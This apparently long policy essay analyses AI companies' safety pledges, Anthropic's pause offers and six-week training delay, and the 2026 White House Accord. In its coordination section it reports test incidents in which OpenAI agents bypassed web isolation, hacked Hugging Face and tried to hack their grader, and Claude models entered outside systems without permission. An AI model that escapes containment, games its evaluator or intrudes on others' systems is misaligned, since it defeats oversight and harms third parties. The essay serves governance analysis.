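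Karnofsky is right about the escape clauses, but the critics have the stronger argument about a shared agreement. In an assurance game, a company keeps its promise only if it expects its rivals to keep theirs, and that expectation falls each time a company rewrites a promise under pressure. Anthropic's candour avoids a worse surprise later, but it doesn't restore the lost trust, so a new promise would have to be harder to change than the old one.

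GovAI points out that the starting point has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Both policies depend on what rivals do, but they can lead to opposite results. If every company starts with strong safeguards and lowers them only when another does, they can all keep them, but if every company waits for the others to adopt strong safeguards first, none will adopt them.

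Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to models that could automate AI research. If its competitors can all show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match them. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that its own model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak protections, when a delay would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic later added, in the July version, that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that these promises don't cover.

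### An offer to stop if others stop

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that improve themselves. The institute argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It wrote that Anthropic expected to do so itself, provided that its leading rivals verifiably did the same. A Lawfare article describes this as a market leader declaring itself ready to halt its most lucrative products.

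The Institute did not offer to stop alone. It argued that a pause by one company would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation the world needs, Quartz (2026) reports. For a pause to be meaningful, several well-resourced companies in several countries would need to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

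This is roughly a conditional commitment, though the institute's wording, "we expect that we would", is weaker than a promise. Anthropic gave up little by making the offer, since nobody could yet meet the condition. Scientific American notes that the offer came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and that some sceptics suspected a business strategy. Anthropic would have to give up much only if competitors accepted, so they could test its sincerity by making the same offer and agreeing on a way to check compliance.

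If two companies each promise to stop when the other stops, both can keep their promises by carrying on, so the promises alone would not start a pause. The companies need something that binds them both at once, such as a contract that takes effect when the last company signs and obliges them all to act if a test gives a specified result. The Institute recognised that a pause needs agreed triggers, conditions for lifting it and someone to adjudicate.

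The trigger has to specify who stops when only one company's model crosses the threshold. If only that company must stop, its competitors can catch up while it waits, but they would have to stop at the same threshold. The leader could therefore lose its lead in that area of capability without falling behind, so it would stand to lose much less by stopping first than it would without an agreement. If every company must stop at once, the leader would keep its advantage, but companies whose models are still below the threshold would have less reason to sign.

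A company may refuse to start a pause if it can't see how the pause would end, so the conditions for ending it matter. A fixed period is easy to verify but may end before the safeguards are ready. If the pause lasts until every company has adequate safeguards, the slowest company can keep the others waiting, perhaps deliberately. Companies could instead resume one at a time, as the same outside judge finds each company's safeguards adequate. That would reward fast work on safety, but it would also give the first company to resume a new lead.

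The adjudicator would have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, whether each company had really stopped, and when each could resume. Without an adjudicator, a company that suspected a competitor of cheating would have to either keep pausing, possibly alone, or break the agreement, so even a mistaken suspicion could end the pause. An adjudicator that could investigate within days would make this less likely and would increase p, the chance of detecting a real breach.

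The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that every company and state would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium, because leading in AI brings commercial and military advantages. It also argues that a pause could not be enforced against a sufficiently powerful government, even with reliable detection. In the model, keeping the promise would not be worthwhile if L were close to zero, even if p were close to 1. This objection is strongest against a worldwide pause, but L could be large among companies under one government's laws.

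### A six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January without waiting for anyone else. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted it, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

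In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap between two companies is three months, six weeks is half of it. He also wrote that US models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants to slow AI development, but he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay was one of several voluntary steps towards the legislation he proposed.

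It is hard to judge from outside how much the pause set Anthropic back. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader thought a fake pause would be so damaging that an employee would expose it. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could settle the question.

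The six-week delay probably does little to postpone danger. The AI Futures Project estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

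Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is describing Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland is describing when dangerous AI arrives. But together their claims make a poor case for delaying a training run alone, since Anthropic would lose substantial ground to competitors to delay dangerous AI by a few days. If competitors had also delayed equivalent training runs, Anthropic would have lost less ground, but research would still have continued at every company.

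Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. If Anthropic kept this up while AI took over AI research, his median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Rivals that want the most safety for a given commercial sacrifice should therefore consider limiting how they use new models internally before agreeing to delay training runs.

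## What companies did with the promises they made from 2023 to 2025

An offer to stop if others stop is worth little unless rivals expect each other to keep their word. AI companies have been making joint safety promises since July 2023, so their record can be checked. Some promises led a company to publish a document, while others led it to change how it worked, for example by letting outsiders test its models before release. A shared threshold would require something harder, such as holding back a finished model, which would make the company lose money or fall behind its rivals. A company may refuse to do that even if it has published every document on time.

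### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. The commitments covered testing, security and public reporting, but none specified a level of ability at which a company had to stop.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. A company got a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

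The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Example of what earned a point | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | Watermarks on images or audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | Describing a model's abilities and limits | 64% |
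| Research on risks to society | Funding or publishing safety research | 55% |
| Sharing information | Telling governments about dangerous abilities | 53% |
| Testing for dangers | Having outside experts attack the model | 35% |
| Helping with society's problems | Training students and workers to use AI | 35% |
| Reports from outsiders | Paying people who find flaws in AI systems | 34% |
| Security of model weights | A programme to detect insider threats | 17% or 23% |

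The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, which is the weakest area by either one. The averages differ only because the text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, while the table gives it all three points.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised public reports under just one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason to keep security details private, so the low security score is weak evidence that they protected their model weights poorly. Other scores are too generous. For example, companies that made no images or audio got full marks for labelling them, while the eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

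The indicators that required a company to deal with outsiders are more informative. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give the US government unpublished information, and only they had tested for every danger on the White House's list. By contrast, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models.

It's hard to tell how much of this the commitments caused. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, while the other companies averaged 41 per cent. The seven original signatories also did much better than the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original seven already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. The scores also can't show whether any company would make a decision that hurt its business, because none of the 30 indicators concerns holding back a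 model.

The two scorers disagreed on 117 of their 480 judgements, largely because the commitments were vague. One commitment was to protect children. Meta got the point for working with child-protection charities, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Rival companies with money at stake would probably disagree more often than two researchers on the same team, which is another reason to prefer a clear threshold, such as whether a model completes a cyber range.

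### Access to unreleased models after Bletchley

The first AI Safety Summit ended at Bletchley Park in England on 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The companies present included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

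The text they endorsed, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), was weaker than Sunak's description of it. The participants recognised the importance of working together on testing and acknowledged that tests should happen before and after deployment. No company promised to hand over a particular model, or to do so by a particular date.

Politico reported the following spring that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK's new institute, now AISI, any models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* summarised the report and the companies' replies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Others in the industry worried about leaked trade secrets and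 delayed releases.

Readers of the newsletter then argued about whether the companies had promised anything. One concluded that the companies had probably violated the spirit of a verbal agreement, but no specific written commitment. That seems right, since none of the companies appears to have denied making an agreement when Politico asked, but none had signed anything that a critic could hold it to. Some early tests may also have been secret. In May 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* stated that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies.

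Access has improved greatly since then. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US government in August 2024, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the center versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Sandle reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters in August 2026 that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies.

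The testing has also changed what companies release. According to CEPA, a think tank, AISI found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before launching the model in 2025. This is the best example from these years of a pledge changing what a company did. It was still a smaller step than deciding to stop, because OpenAI could sell the model after fixing the flaws.

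Companies still give testers access to their models voluntarily, and rivals can't easily find out which companies have done so. In January 2026 Narayan declined to tell parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, citing commercial and security sensitivities (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan, 2026). Withholding this information may be a reasonable way to keep companies cooperating with a government, but it doesn't help rivals check on one another. An agreement on thresholds could have the tester publish each model's name and the date it was received, even if the results stayed private.

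### Twenty signatures and twelve policies

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 come closest of the pledges from these years to an agreement on thresholds, because signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below a set limit. The signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next major summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax later joined the original sixteen companies.

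Each company that signed chose its own threshold, so the promises did not create a common one. A company could keep its promise by setting its threshold at a level of risk that its models were unlikely to reach for years.

METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows published policies from twelve of the twenty signatories, including ten of the original sixteen and two of the four that joined later. METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks also covers twelve. The list shows no policy from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi or the Chinese developer Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices, and xAI's was still a draft.

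Twelve of the twenty signatories had policies, but only eight of those policies gave conditions for halting development, the most demanding part of the Seoul promise. Anthropic, one of the eight, then dropped its promise to pause.

Publishing a framework is easy, so a signatory that hasn't done so gives its rivals little reason to trust it with harder commitments. Some of the companies without one may not be building models dangerous enough for the omission to matter much. That excuse is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), which the Future of Life Institute counts among nine leading AI companies. Neither had published a full framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

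### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that this appeared to break Google's 2023 promise to the White House to publish a report with every major release that advanced the state of the art. Google had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published a six-page card about three weeks later. On 28 April it replaced that card with a 17-page one, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, according to TIME.

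That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, calling the delay a breach of trust and a violation of the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that AISI and other outsiders had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). TIME established that AISI had received the model only after its release.

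Google's best defence is that it had called the March release a preview, and that the Seoul text didn't say when the promised public reports were due. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google's defence is weaker on another Seoul promise, to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. The April card mentioned external testers but didn't name them, and Google confirmed AISI's role only in August.

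OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This argument fits the wording of the White House commitments. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. But the developer decides which of its models count, and it may be tempted to leave one out when a report would be inconvenient. The parties to a threshold could avoid that problem by testing every model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

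Companies have also disagreed with outsiders about what counts as keeping a promise. Meta said that publishing material about its models met its White House commitment to share information, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information shared beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but they gave it no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Both companies may have acted in good faith, because the White House text never defined what would be enough.

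### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence ran up to 3 June and covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area by their own absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

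In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. They scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The companies got better grades for their safety frameworks than for preparing for the danger those frameworks are meant to address. In the institute's two-page summary, the best grade for safety frameworks was B−. The best grade for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control, was D+, and six of the nine companies failed. The reviewers also found that some companies' policies left it unclear who could stop a model. They couldn't identify a body within Google DeepMind that could halt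 a deployment independently of the executives, and OpenAI's leadership could overrule the company's safety advisory group. xAI had thresholds but no procedure for acting on them when deciding whether to deploy a model.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers behind these grades, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share the institute's concern about advanced AI. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed. Four companies, among them xAI and Mistral, didn't answer the survey, so they may have lost marks for things they do but don't publish. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers can add whatever controls they need. That objection may be fair for some of the indicators,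 but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised at Seoul.

A company can also get a bad grade without breaking a promise. DeepSeek failed, but it had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. The index's most useful finding for judging whether companies keep their word is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger line. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts. The finding doesn't depend much on the panel's views about AI risk, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

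### What the pledges built

Defenders of voluntary pledges can point to how much the UK government's AI expertise has grown since before the pledges. In June 2023 its technology department had one AI researcher. The UK's AI institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and the AI Security Institute now has over 100 technical staff. It has also released Inspect, its software for testing models, for anyone to use. This makes it easier for two evaluators to run the same test in the same way, which any shared threshold would need.

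The government set up and paid for this institute, so its work can't be credited entirely to the pledges. The companies contributed access to their models. Without that access, the staff could have tested only what the public could already use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. The other nine companies published theirs afterwards, and it's reasonable to think that many of them would not have written one so soon without a public deadline.

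The companies also intended to follow the White House commitments only until regulation covered the same issues, and laws in California, New York and the EU have since covered some of them. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached. This partly supports the defence, because lawmakers had working drafts to build on, but it also suggests that legal deadlines get companies to do things that the pledges alone had not.

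However, Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. If that satisfies politicians, a pledge may delay the law it was supposed to prepare for. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, but also the ones that govern the most capable systems. The ratings are one analyst's judgement. Still, nearly three years after the White House commitments, AI governance relied heavily on voluntary pledges that were meant to be a stopgap.

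The defence is convincing about documents and testing, but much less so about costly decisions. No signatory is publicly known to have abandoned or withheld a finished model between 2023 and 2025 because it crossed a threshold set under the Seoul commitments. Perhaps no model crossed a threshold that would have required this, so the absence of such a case isn't evidence of broken promises. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions against biological weapons that let them keep selling their models.

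The harder promises were seriously tested only as models approached the thresholds, and by June 2026 the four leading American signatories had loosened theirs. Two months later, OpenAI decided to slow its work on Astra. This is a single case, but it is the best evidence so far that a company will give something up because of a threshold it set for itself.

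## The 2026 turn to coordination and the White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, the leaders of rival AI companies began to say that they should slow down together. One cause was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Deutscher reports that the agents were taking part in a test and that the model behind the breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that, without being asked, attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the grader scoring its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

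Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

### A request for the means to slow down

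Also in July, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,386 signatories. They warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities may grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

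The signatories wanted companies to have the option of slowing down, but they did not ask any company to do so yet and named no test result that should make one do so. This may be why the statement attracted such senior people, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

They disagreed about whether companies should wait for governments. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said pacing "works only if it is done internationally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the US government became involved.

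### The statements of 12 September

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weaker models of the time. He thought they could learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

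Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step alone and called on governments to require it of the others.
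2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei expects parts of this to be legally difficult and to need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the third step calls for agreement between rival states. Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

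A shared threshold would belong in the second step. Pacing is a different commitment because Amodei wants companies to slow down now, before any test result requires it. That burden starts immediately, so someone who doubts that dangerous AI is near has much less reason to accept pacing than to accept Karnofsky's bargain.

Amodei comes close to stating a condition. He wants companies to take "adequate time" to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, though he doesn't want to halt training or technical progress. To turn this into a threshold, the companies would have to agree on what an evaluator must find before a developer can go ahead.

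Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman followed at half past twelve with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." That evening Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

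Musk's endorsement was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown and Giansiracusa had predicted he would refuse one. But his three-word agreement didn't commit him to anything, and neither he nor the others named a speed, a test or a date. Altman did accept one specific measure. ABC News reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

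The companies also had political reasons to speak up. The midterm elections were less than two months away, members of Congress were pressing for action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

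The companies' next actions are better evidence of how serious they were. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in embedded evaluators within about two months. Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That was a smaller sacrifice than it seems, since Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). This is the strongest evidence of the three, because a company that holds back a model gives up revenue. But OpenAI made the decision alone, and it didn't oblige any competitor to do the same.

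### The Accord, clause by clause

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay. Trump signed it with Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI.

"Superintelligence" in the title just means AI, although the word usually means AI far more capable than people, so the title doesn't refer to a threshold. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed the same day, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) likewise explain the phrase as Trump's preferred name for the technology in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

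The Accord has four layers of controls and auditing, plus an agreement to hold regular meetings. It has very little of what a working threshold would need: a stated level of ability, a test for it, a trigger that obliges the developer to act on the result, and a penalty for failing to act.

| Clause | Threshold | Test | Trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | No level of ability, but models should not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Monitoring, with no named test | None | None |
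| Internal checking team | None | Checks that the controls work | The company should fix any problems found | None |
| External auditor or evaluator | None | Assesses the controls, with no stated standard | None | None |
| Independent board committee | None | Reviews the reports of the others | The committee should make sure that the company fixes problems | None |
| Regular meetings on standards | None yet | None yet | None yet | None |

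Under the first clause, companies monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. Mascellino lists hacking, biological and chemical threats among the risks. If the Accord had applied in April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to monitor their models' hacking ability, but neither would have had to act when its model completed the 32-step cyber range.

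The same clause also calls on companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is the closest the Accord comes to a line everyone could recognise, since an agent that breaks into another company's network has clearly crossed it. But the rule covers only behaviour, so a model able to break into almost any network could still comply as long as it stayed where its developer put it. By the time a model breaks the rule, it has already hacked someone, so a precursor test would give earlier warning.

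The July incident shows what the other clauses could add. OpenAI already had a control to keep the model off the web, but it failed. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't do much if executives can ignore its warnings.

The board committee is a sensible response to that problem. It receives reports from the team that runs the controls, the team that checks them and the external auditor, so executives would no longer be the only people to hear a warning. It could also fill the gap that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw at Google DeepMind, if the company gave it the power to stop a model. The committee's role under the clause is only to make sure that problems are fixed, so a company could keep selling a model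 while fixing it.

The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is different from testing every company's models against the same threshold. Suppose one company requires extra safeguards once a model completes a single attack on a cyber range, and another requires them only when a model succeeds half the time. An auditor could find that both companies' controls work as intended, even though a model with a 20 per cent success rate would need the safeguards only at the first company.

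Audits of this kind could still show whether each company follows its own safety framework. Rivals have good reason to want that after the late reports and rewritten promises of the past three years. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, so rivals would learn of a failure only if the company or the auditor disclosed it. The clause accepts either an auditor or an "evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to satisfy it with the evaluators they have already taken on.

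The regular meetings are the only part of the Accord in which the companies deal with one another, so a common minimum standard would most likely have to come from those meetings. The companies would have earlier work to build on. Deutscher reports that in 2025 the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits, developed with several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives from large firms. A framework like this can help auditors apply the same methods, but companies also have to agree on how capable a model can become before they must hold it back.

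### Dates for the Accord's promises

The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Trump talked about a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort, and the resulting task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published a set of dates that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

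| Step for each company | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | End of January 2027 |

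Dates make the promises much easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name. The commitment to hold a board committee meeting is looser. The White House says only that the companies "will aim to" hold it, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The order of the dates is awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee could hold its first review in January without an audit to read. Each company also sets its own standards. Six companies could each meet the January deadline with a different minimum, which would bring them no closer to a common one than their existing safety frameworks do.

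The meeting did produce one joint judgement about what AI can do. The Jerusalem Post reports that officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". So the forum can discuss a particular dangerous ability within weeks of its appearance. A threshold would have to specify in advance which discoveries would count as a threat and what the company responsible would then have to do.

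### Whether the Accord is better than waiting

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the Accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, and said innovation can make models safer as well as more capable.

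The best argument for the Accord is that the companies could start at once, while an international agreement was not close. In late September the United States and China had agreed only on a channel for handling AI incidents, and Trump said of wider cooperation, "Why would I want to do anything?" He had also ruled out new restrictions at home. Given those positions, if the companies had held out for a stronger joint text that autumn, they would probably have ended up with none. The Accord also leaves room for binding rules over time, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

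But the Accord came together quickly partly because it left out the most difficult parts. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of its measures, or had promised to. An agreement that adds little to what companies are already doing can't show whether they would keep a promise that hurt their business. Amodei called it only "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

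Critics also object to the lack of enforcement. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that the public should put so much faith in self-policing, given the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center, thinks that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. The model of two companies that cross the same threshold supports much of this criticism, because the Accord is weak on both detection and penalties. The auditors may make it more likely that somebody notices a breach, but rivals can't respond if only the board hears about it. The penalty for ignoring the Accord might be losing the president's goodwill, which could matter a lot to some signatories. But none of them can know how much, or whether he would care about a missed audit.

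Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, focuses on the auditors. The Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit missed the main risks, and still claim to have complied. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks of audit quality.

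Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and would gain from rules that required accredited auditors. Her complaint about missing definitions still holds, since anyone can check the text for them. Her proposed remedies warrant more caution, because accreditation might shut out small research groups such as METR, which know the most about testing frontier models but have less experience of formal auditing. Desai accepts that neither kind of expertise is enough by itself.

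Common rules for auditors would make the Accord more credible, but they would not by themselves create a threshold. The companies could add one at their regular meetings. They would have to name a test, choose one evaluator to run it on every signatory's models, and agree to hold back any model that passes until the evaluator is satisfied with the model's safeguards. The evaluator would also have to tell the other signatories the result. Anterola and colleagues' lowest floor, a single completed attack on the April cyber range, would be an easy threshold to try first because it would require little of the leading developers beyond keeping safeguards that most of them say they want anyway.

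## Whether competitors may lawfully make such an agreement

If six companies agreed to hold back any model that passed a given test, they would be competitors agreeing not to sell a product. Competition law exists largely to prevent such deals, because customers usually lose when rivals stop competing. In 2024 Anthropic told a US government agency that regulators should explain what safety coordination the law already allows, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

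### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, so the companies lose once someone proves the agreement existed, whatever their reasons. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output usually fall into this group.

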